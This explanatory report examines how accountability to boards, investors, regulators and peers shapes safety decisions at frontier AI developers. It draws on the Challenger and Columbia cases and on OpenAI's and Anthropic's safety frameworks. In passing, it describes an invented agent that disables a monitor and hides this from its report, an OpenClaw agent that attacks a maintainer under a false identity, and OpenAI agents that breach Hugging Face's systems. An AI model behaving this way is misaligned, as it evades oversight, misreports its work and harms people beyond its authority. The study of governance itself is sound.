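# How accountability shapes safety decisions at frontier AI developers

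## Who can demand an explanation from an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. They regularly make decisions that change how much danger their systems pose to other people. They answer for these decisions to several parties at once: their own managers and directors, the investors who pay for the computing, governments, fellow researchers and outside testers. This accountability affects safety because people tend to decide differently when they expect to have to explain themselves, and because an explanation that satisfies an investor may not satisfy a regulator.

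Safety-relevant decisions are those that change the risk an AI system poses. The developer first decides whether to train a model, and whether to continue if something unexpected happens during training. It then decides whether to use the model internally, which can happen long before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. It also decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions, and later whether to pause or withdraw it. Throughout this process, it decides what to disclose about test results and accidents.

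Several developers have published rules for these decisions, called safety frameworks, which link measured capabilities or risks to required safeguards and approvals. Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain protections are in place and a senior executive has signed off. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own rules and usually runs many of the tests, so it matters a good deal whether anyone else can ask how it applied the rules.

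### What counts as accountability

People use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to hold the European Union's institutions to account, Bovens compared the popular concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one, which researchers on AI have since adopted. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a boss, a court, a parliament, a professional body or even a journalist.

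The relationship has three phases. The actor first informs the forum about what it did and, if something went wrong, why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, which may lead to a fine, a dismissal, bad publicity or a reward. Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence, where the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. He insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not be imposed, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information as it pleases.

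Scholars disagree about how much power the forum needs. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, argued that it needs only the power to punish a refusal to explain, not the power to punish the conduct itself. By that standard, a regulator that could fine a developer for withholding a test report, but could do nothing about a reckless release, would still hold the developer to account. Bovens's version seems to require something more, even if only public embarrassment. Lindberg added two conditions that matter a good deal for AI companies. The actor must have some discretion, since there is little point in questioning someone whose decisions are controlled by others, and there must be a standard to judge by. A safety framework can supply that standard by stating how much danger is too much. Without a written limit, outsiders may find a release alarming but have little to measure it against.

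Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

A person is responsible for an outcome if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. A researcher can feel responsible for a model without owing anyone an explanation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Watson to distinguish attributing an outcome to a person from holding that person to account. Attribution concerns only the person and the act, while accountability also requires other people, who demand certain conduct and react when they do not get it.

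Transparency means making information available, without requiring any particular person to read it or anyone to answer questions about it. A developer that posts a long test report on its website has been transparent, but accountability begins when someone with a right to an answer asks why the report omits a test.

Liability is exposure to a legal remedy such as damages. Cooper and colleagues note that it can fall on people who did not directly cause the harm, because they can afford to pay or hold a certain position. A company can also pay to settle a claim without explaining anything. In *Accountability and ethics*, Dubnick (2003) treated liability and answerability as separate forms of accountability, alongside blameworthiness and attributability. Bovens's definition is closest to answerability but also includes consequences.

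The actor here is always a person or a company, never the AI model. Nobody can sue a model or make it feel remorse. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its study of arrangements in which accountability cannot work at all, and applies its framework to one system, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project that rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so there was no one to question.

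Outsiders know which company to question about a frontier model, but they can seldom tell who within it contributed what, because a release passes through researchers, testers, lawyers, product managers and executives. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. An outside forum can get round it by holding the whole company to account, or by holding the chief executive to account and leaving them to question everyone below.

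### Four types, and a fifth for companies

The same organisation can be held accountable in different ways. *Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987) sets out four types of accountability in its analysis of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The types differ in whether control over the organisation comes from inside or outside, and whether it is tight or loose. The arrangement below follows Imperial's university lecture notes, *Accountability*, and matches Lindberg's.

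| | Control from inside | Control from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight control** | **Hierarchical:** staff answer to superiors, under internal rules and close supervision | **Legal:** the organisation answers to a body that can enforce law or contract |
| **Loose control** | **Professional:** experts answer to the standards and judgement of fellow experts, and managers give them latitude | **Political:** the organisation answers to outside constituencies, such as elected officials and the public, whose expectations it must satisfy |

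Romzek and Dubnick call the hierarchical type "bureaucratic". Professional accountability counts as internal, even though many of an expert's peers work elsewhere, because it works through experts the organisation employs. A manager who cannot judge a test of a model's hacking ability has to rely on the specialist who ran it, and the specialist judges the work as others in the field would.

These types can conflict even when every forum behaves reasonably. In *Living Accountability*, Romzek (2015) recalled a city administrator who received an award from a professional society at lunch and lost his job at the city commission's meeting that evening. He had to satisfy several groups and could not please them all. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, so the verdicts differ.

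Romzek and Dubnick were writing about public agencies, which have no owners. A private AI company has owners and needs a great deal of their money to train its next model. Shareholder accountability, meaning answering to those who own or finance the company, therefore has to be added to the other four types. Lindberg calls it business accountability and describes it as internal and tight, which would put it in the same cell as the hierarchical type. But the owners hold the people at the top to account, whereas in a hierarchy superiors hold their subordinates to account. The two types also differ in content, because Lindberg's shareholders have a common interest in profit, unlike the users of a service. Shareholders consider a safety problem mainly as a threat to revenue or to the value of the company.

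In political accountability, voters delegate power to a legislature, the legislature to ministers, and ministers to agencies, so each can call the next to account. No such chain connects voters to a private AI developer. A company's accountability to the general public is closer to what Bovens calls social accountability, which is largely voluntary and often lacks any means of judgement or sanction. Public anger can still drive away a company's customers or staff, but it usually takes a legislature to turn that anger into an order.

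### What each forum can do

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) lists several forums that already apply to AI developers: managers who review their work, regulators who audit companies, and interest groups that start their own audits and publicise the results. The table below gives a fuller list in general terms, though the details vary by company and country. The last column covers stop authority, which is the power to halt an activity rather than only advise halting it.

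| Forum | What it can ask | What it can see | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and senior managers (hierarchical) | Anything about their staff's work | Whatever staff record and pass upwards | Approve, reassign, promote, dismiss | Yes |
| Board of directors (top of the hierarchy, often chosen by shareholders) | Anything about the company's affairs | Mostly what executives bring to it | Replace the chief executive, set conditions | Usually, if it hears in time |
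| Investors (shareholder) | Questions about money, strategy and large risks | Financial reports, plus whatever their contracts entitle them to | Vote, sell, refuse further funding | Rarely, and then through contract rights or the board |
| Regulators and courts (legal) | Whatever a statute or lawsuit allows | Official filings, and internal documents they can compel | Impose fines, damages or orders | Only where the law gives them that power |
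| Elected officials and the public (political) | Anything, though the company may decline unless the law compels it | Press reports, hearings, published documents | Criticise, boycott, pass laws | Not directly |
| Professional peers (professional) | Questions about methods, evidence and reasoning | Raw results if they work there, publications if they do not | Criticise, refuse to endorse, resign | No, unless the company's rules give experts a veto |
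| Outside assessors (professional, and legal where a contract or statute backs them) | Questions within an agreed scope | The models and documents the developer shares | Report, and publish if the agreement allows | No, unless law or contract requires their approval |

The people who know most about a system's test results have the least power to stop its launch. Testers see the raw results, but the authority over the launch belongs to a board that sees a summary. Outside bodies that hold a developer to account are even less well informed, because they can often get detailed information only if the developer cooperates. Kun puts this difficulty at the centre of AI accountability. He contrasts AI with older industries, where makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a device that fails to connect, and carmakers accept inspection because the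 law requires it. In his judgement, neither the market nor the law was yet strong enough to reliably secure similar scrutiny of AI products.

A forum without powers of its own can still matter if a forum with powers listens to it. Ombudsmen and audit offices mostly work this way. They expose a failing, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. An outside assessor of AI models is in much the same position if it is free to pass on its findings.

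Some forums, though, exist only as long as the company wants them. Google set up an external advisory council on AI ethics and cancelled it in 2019 after objections to some of its members. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) lists the council among technology companies' failed attempts to bring in outside experts. Percy and most of his co-authors worked for a gambling-software company. Their paper also counts softer forms of influence as accountability. Under Bovens's stricter test, it is doubtful that a body the company can dissolve at will counts as a forum, unless dissolving it would harm the company in some way.

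### An invented example: a bad result one week before release

In this hypothetical case, a developer is a week away from releasing an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A tester finds that in 7 of 200 trial runs, the model switched off a monitoring program it had been told to leave running, then reported the task as finished without mentioning this. Nobody knows why, and a proper investigation would take three weeks. The company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could "undermine human oversight", but its drafters did not specify whether switching off a monitor in 3.5 per cent of runs in an artificial test meets that description.

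The product executive answers to the chief executive for the launch date, and customers have already made plans around it. She expects a clear yes or no by Thursday, and some evidence that the behaviour would ever appear in ordinary use. The safety team thinks the model should wait until somebody can explain the seven runs. Its members report to the same chief executive, but they also have in mind other researchers in the field, who would ask why they stopped at 200. So hierarchical and professional accountability conflict over whether an unexplained result is enough to delay a launch when nobody has shown a danger or ruled one out.

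The board expects to hear about anything serious before the press reports it, and it expects a recommendation rather than raw data. Its next meeting is two days after the launch. Somebody could call an emergency meeting, but they would first have to decide that the finding is serious, which is still in dispute. If the directors do hear about the finding, they will probably get a one-paragraph summary that leaves out much of the doubt.

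In a hypothetical country, a regulator enforces a law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. It expects a dated record of who applied the rules and how. The safety team would write one anyway, since researchers keep notes so that others can check their work. But the company's lawyers suggest discussing the matter by phone, because an email with the words "this crosses our line" would be awkward evidence if the company still released the model. The legal duty to explain therefore gives the company a reason to record less of its thinking.

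The investor is about to put in more money on the understanding that the model launches this month. He expects the developer to meet that date and avoid nasty surprises. These expectations may conflict, because a delay costs some revenue now and a public failure could cost far more later, so he is not simply on the product executive's side. But he will learn of a delay at once and may never hear about seven strange test runs.

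The outside researcher tested an earlier version under a confidentiality agreement and found no such behaviour. The company intends to cite her work at the launch. She expects to be told about the new result and wants either a correction or permission to publish. The safety team is unsure about publication because a full description might help someone provoke the behaviour deliberately. The product executive would prefer to discuss it after the launch.

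The chief executive has three plausible options. He can release the model on time and argue later, if the regulator asks, that 3.5 per cent fell short of the framework's threshold. He can release it without its ability to act unsupervised, which removes most of the immediate risk but also the feature customers were waiting for. Or he can delay the release for three weeks, which is the cautious choice for the public but doesn't address the model's use inside the company. Engineers there have been using it on their own systems for a month, and someone would have to raise that as a separate decision.

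During the week, only the safety team, the product executive, the company's lawyers and the chief executive know about the seven runs. The board, the regulator, the investor and the outside researcher can influence the choice only if the chief executive imagines what they would say. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a bad verdict from a forum they answer to and adjust their policies beforehand. This influence weakens if the chief executive thinks that none of the four will ever find out.

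## Conflicting demands and overruled warnings at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. By about 11 p.m., the company's managers had reversed that advice. The people involved later testified in detail about what they told each other, so the case shows unusually clearly how a safety objection can be overruled even when nobody wants an accident. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a similar dispute, which makes it possible to check whether the reforms after Challenger worked.

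### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The boosters came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Launch approval passed up through four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware, project managers at centres such as Marshall reviewed it, Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, made the final decision.

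Gas had damaged the O-rings on several earlier flights, and NASA listed the joint they sealed among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage, then waived it six times in a row. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

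On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) and more gas leaked past a seal than on any other launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to prepare a recommendation and told them this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

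Two Marshall managers interpreted a short first call at 5:45 p.m. differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich, and he later confirmed to the Presidential Commission that this had been his decision.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold rubber would harden and close the joint too slowly. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had leaked as well. Boisjoly replied that a colder flight had leaked far more, as he had seen when he inspected the parts. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA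 not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to the authority to stop the launch, if it held its position. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. He also complained that the new limit might delay launches until April, though witnesses remembered his words differently. He later said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without one.

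Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the Utah group took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers on a pad and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, until both concluded that nobody was listening. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the seal could survive three times the worst erosion so far and that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Kilminster read out the new position, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

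Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most useful testimony in the case. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its hardware was ready to fly. That evening, he told the Presidential Commission, he and his colleagues had to try to prove that it would not work, and they could not. The data were too poor to show either that the joint would fail or that it would hold, so the decision to launch depended on which side had to prove its case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met the demand, since five of the joints held even on the day of the launch. An AI safety team with a few unexplained test results can easily end up in the same position.

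At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. A written launch criterion covered the weather in the recovery area and required them to discuss it with him. No criterion covered the temperature of the joint, so Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a matter for his own level, and one that Thiokol had settled. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard about the dispute at 5 a.m. and did not pass it on either, because he was outside the formal reporting line. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known about the dispute. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the Commission to the call with Thiokol.

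Aldrich did receive an objection from Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter. On the morning of the launch, ice covered parts of the pad, and Rockwell told him it could not assure NASA that flying was safe. Aldrich did not take this as a refusal, and the launch went ahead. The Presidential Commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

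### Romzek and Dubnick: other demands displaced the experts

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Romzek and Dubnick thought this explanation too narrow. They argued that NASA was trying to satisfy several legitimate demands at once, and that its efforts to meet political and hierarchical demands distracted it from professional accountability, which had been its strength in the 1960s.

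The political demand came from the promises NASA had made to win support for the shuttle. After the Moon landings, Congress was less willing to pay for space travel, so NASA promised a vehicle that would fly often and cover much of its own cost. It then had to keep to a launch schedule to protect its funding. Everyone in the teleconference could understand, without an instruction from Congress, that a delay until April would put that schedule and funding at risk.

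Hierarchical accountability shaped what people thought they were entitled to say. Lucas cited the reporting line to explain his silence. Boisjoly testified that managers had every right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves, so he saw no point in going further. The Online Ethics Center quotes another opponent of the launch as saying "it's his prerogative" about his boss's decision not to pursue his objection. These engineers had met their duty to their superiors by reporting a concern. If they had seen themselves as answering mainly to their profession, they might have been slower to accept that the matter was closed.

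Thiokol's contract with NASA added a demand that does not fit neatly into either category. Marshall supervised Thiokol and was supposed to rely on its independent judgement of the boosters. But Thiokol depended on Marshall for business, so it had a commercial reason to give the answer Marshall seemed to want.

This explanation accounts well for the half-hour in Utah, but less well for the years before, when the experts had plenty of opportunities to ground the shuttle and recommended that it fly.

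### Vaughan: the experts had accepted the danger

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Vaughan (1997) summarised her research in NASA's archived records, which showed that the Thiokol engineers who protested on 27 January had themselves assessed the O-rings for years and repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that the managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions.

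Vaughan's best-known concept is the normalisation of deviance. The O-rings were not meant to suffer any damage. When the first damage appeared, engineers analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next case then looked less surprising, and they again widened what they considered acceptable. Vaughan distinguished three kinds of signal that made this seem reasonable at the time. Some signals were mixed, because several good flights followed a bad one. Others were weak, such as the leak in January 1985, which followed a run of cold nights that nobody expected to see again. By the middle of that year the signals had become routine, because erosion was so frequent, and engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

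Vaughan's *System Effects* describes two conditions that kept this going. The first was a culture of production, which merged technical standards with the demands of rules, cost and schedule, so that NASA would stop flights for an obvious threat but not to investigate an ambiguous one. The second was structural secrecy, in which NASA's own structure obscured how serious a problem was, even though no one was hiding it. Senior reviewers knew that the O-rings had eroded, but they depended on the project team to tell them what the erosion meant, and the team believed it was safe.

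Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, used the NASA case to argue against the common view of managers as "amoral calculators" who weigh the gains from wrongdoing against the likely punishment. She cited a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed such careful weighing. If she is right, heavier penalties would have had little effect at NASA, because the managers did not believe they were gambling with lives.

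Some of Vaughan's evidence about the night before the Challenger launch doesn't fit the simple story of brave engineers and reckless managers. She found that some engineers favoured the launch, though the Commission called only opponents to testify. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. The engineers proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, but their charts included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F. During the break in the teleconference, people in Alabama and Florida expected a cancellation, and the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing whom to call. Boisjoly, however, testified that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts could be true if the engineers who supported the launch kept quiet.

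Her claim that managers followed the rules needs some qualification. NASA required project managers to report critical problems upwards but let them decide which problems were critical. Mulloy and Reinartz could therefore comply by deciding that the O-rings were not a critical problem. Aldrich also told the Presidential Commission that Marshall and headquarters had reviewed the joint in the summer of 1985 without involving his office, which he believed went against the programme's documented reporting channels.

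### Where the explanations conflict

Romzek and Dubnick, and Vaughan, agree that Congress and the bureaucracy changed how NASA worked, but they disagree about the role of professional standards. Romzek and Dubnick argue that those standards were a protection that NASA neglected. Vaughan argues that they were still in force and helped to defeat the engineers, because NASA's technical culture required a launch recommendation to rest on numbers, not on an experienced person's unease. The remedies differ too. Giving experts more authority makes sense if others have pushed them aside, but it does much less if the experts have already persuaded themselves to accept the fault.

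Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish between the explanations. One is how NASA treated warnings backed by good data. If schedule and hierarchy had simply displaced expertise, we would expect managers to have overridden these warnings too. But Vaughan noted that NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. This supports her explanation.

It is also unclear whether managers demanded equally good data from people who wanted to fly. Demanding it only from people who wanted to delay would suggest that more than technical concerns influenced the managers, whereas demanding it from everyone would be a professional standard, however badly it suited the occasion. Lund said that Marshall had never treated Thiokol this way before, which suggests a double standard, but Hardy remembered an ordinary technical argument. Earlier meetings cannot be used to settle the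 question, because no engineers had ever recommended against a launch the night before it.

The last kind of evidence is what the engineers privately believed when they approved earlier launches. If they signed despite thinking the joint unsafe, their superiors' demands had overridden their judgement, whereas if they thought it safe, their standards had drifted. The Presidential Commission found documents showing growing frustration among some Thiokol engineers during 1985. But Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions and that the cold changed his mind.

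On this evidence, Vaughan better explains the years before the accident, but Romzek and Dubnick better explain the reversal. Mason testified that the managers had considered a test in which damaged O-rings still sealed, but they had no new data on the cold. The people making the decision had changed, and so had the people they were trying to satisfy.

### Columbia and the reforms

After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office, moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, brought astronauts into management, let engineers attend every stage of the flight reviews and set up systems to track recurring faults. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return 16 days later, killing its crew of seven.

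The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same drift in NASA's treatment of foam strikes that Vaughan had found with the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but after years of them NASA treated repairing the damage as routine maintenance. Faults within past experience were given the reassuring label "in-family". NASA had introduced this label after Challenger to direct more attention to unfamiliar faults, and familiar ones got less attention as a result.

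Engineers wanted pictures of the wing and tried several ways to get them. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Department of Defense for images. Programme managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the staff had not used the proper channels. The team assessing the damage made its own request through the engineering directorate at the Johnson Space Center. Managers told it to show a "mandatory need" but did not explain how. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this circular, since the team had to prove the strike was dangerous before it could get the pictures that might prove it. Unlike Boisjoly, who lacked time, Columbia's engineers had days in which someone could have taken the photographs.

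Meanwhile, the team used a computer model called Crater well outside its validated range and reported that the results were uncertain. A manager condensed their presentation into a short spoken briefing for the mission's leaders that left out the uncertainty. By then the engineers had dropped their slide about the need for better images. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether anyone had anything to add, they said nothing. Ham was also due to manage launch integration for the next flight and did not want that flight delayed.

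The Presidential Commission had wanted an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office at headquarters, but each centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. Vaughan explained that these organisations got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts then reduced their staff, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one person holding at least three safety posts. No safety representative had taken part in the Challenger teleconference, and the representatives who attended the meetings about Columbia's foam listened and agreed.

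The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation than it looks, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer. The cancelled request and the safety funding are matters of record that don't depend on her theory. They also give some support to Romzek and Dubnick, who warned in 1987 that the reforms under way might make NASA's problems worse by moving it further from professional accountability. The Board found that allegiance to hierarchy and procedure had replaced deference to engineers. But 16 years of budget cuts and outsourcing came in between, so it is hard to say how much of this the reforms caused.

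The Columbia case is also evidence that not everyone was following the rules. Managers held the engineers to protocol, but their own mission management team did not meet on a regular schedule and let informal influence shape its decisions.

### Koppell: five meanings of accountability

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, offered a more general explanation of why an organisation with many overseers can disappoint all of them. He was writing about ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet domain names, which had to deal with the American government, the domain-name industry and internet users at large. He argued that people who demand accountability may mean that an organisation should do any of five things: reveal the facts of its performance (transparency), face consequences (liability), do what those with authority over it want (controllability), follow laws, professional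 norms and other rules (responsibility), or meet the needs or demands of the people it serves (responsiveness).

An organisation has what Koppell calls "multiple accountabilities disorder" when it tries to be accountable in every sense without deciding which comes first. It behaves one way for one audience and another way for the next, and each switch undoes some of what it did before. It can therefore fail in every sense, and may end up neither obedient enough for its overseers nor responsive enough for its users.

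The shuttle programme fits this only in part. It produced enormous amounts of paperwork but was hardly transparent, since several inches of readiness documents for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-ring problem. It had promised Congress more flights than it had the resources to deliver. Liability was weak too. In his essay *Accountability*, Boisjoly complained that those involved in the decision had changed jobs or retired without penalty, and that Thiokol had not paid the $10 million its contract required if its hardware caused a disaster. According to press reports, the company was to accept $10 million less in profit instead. Boisjoly was suing both Thiokol and NASA at the time.

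On the night of the teleconference, though, the managers consistently put schedule and procedure first rather than switching between audiences. Koppell's pattern appears over a longer period. Safety came first after Challenger, then cost and schedule regained influence during the 1990s. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that organisations often slide back like this as a crisis fades and outside pressure to meet operating goals returns.

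### Five routes from conflict to decision

Together, the NASA cases and Koppell's argument suggest five ways conflicting demands can change a safety decision. The table lists the evidence each would leave in the records of an organisation such as an AI developer.

| Route | What changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of expertise | People who answer for a schedule, a customer or a budget take over a judgement that specialists would otherwise make | The recommendation changes but the data do not; managers vote and specialists do not |
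| Reversed burden of proof | Objectors must show that an action is dangerous, though its supporters would normally have to show that it is safe | Demands for proof that objectors cannot get in time, or cannot get without the decision-maker's help |
| Filtered information | Each level passes up only what it thinks the next level needs or the rules require | Doubts in the original analysis that are missing from the summary |
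| Drifting standards | The limit moves to accommodate the latest anomaly | Repeated waivers, lower risk classifications, past near misses cited as evidence of safety |
| Alternation between forums | The organisation satisfies whichever forum is pressing hardest, then turns to another | Safeguards introduced after an incident and weakened once attention moves elsewhere |

These routes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. An AI developer could prevent much of the filtering by letting its safety team report directly to the board. But if the directors then asked the team to prove that a model was dangerous, the team could still lose the argument, much as Rockwell did after taking its concern about the ice directly to Aldrich.

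## The internal chain from a safety finding to a decision

NASA's written reporting rules affected what Aldrich heard on the night before the Challenger launch. Frontier AI developers also have written rules for who tests a model, who sees the results and who may proceed despite them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive usually makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague, and the board often gets involved after that. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils.

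### OpenAI: advisers recommend, leadership decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A finding near the High threshold could therefore delay a release, and one near the Critical threshold could also interrupt research.

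At OpenAI, staff report on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or somebody he designates, makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. Because OpenAI's framework gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable, the chief executive can overrule the group without violating the framework.

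The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The conflicting accounts left it unclear who was assessing these risks, which matters because testers who move into a product group start reporting to managers who want to ship the product.

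OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its unreleased model Astra was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it rewrote the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

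By 18 November, OpenAI was describing a stricter procedure than the one in that text. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Under such a procedure, the engineers in the invented example could not have used their agent for a month without anybody reviewing that use.

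However, the same post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so someone has to choose which ones the group sees. NASA's project managers made a similar choice when they decided which problems were critical enough to report.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation.

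### Anthropic: two signatures and a long report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy.

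They must then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Sending the comments is a sensible protection against filtered information. Unlike Columbia's managers, Anthropic's directors should receive the specialists' doubts in writing, although not until after the decision.

The board and the trust themselves have to approve going ahead only when the case for it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

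If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis rather than waiting for the next Risk Report. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the public may learn about those risks well after staff have started using the model. Anthropic does conduct a review before internal deployment, which is the subject of a section in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

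Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. A report about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one director, but the policy does not require the officer to be free of research or commercial duties, and it does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

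At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the full Risk Report. Until July, the company had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Even with 200 readers, Anthropic would find it hard to hide a worrying result the way the company in the invented example could.

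A recent case shows how much the procedure depends on judgement. One of the policy's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models. The day before the filing, the company had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

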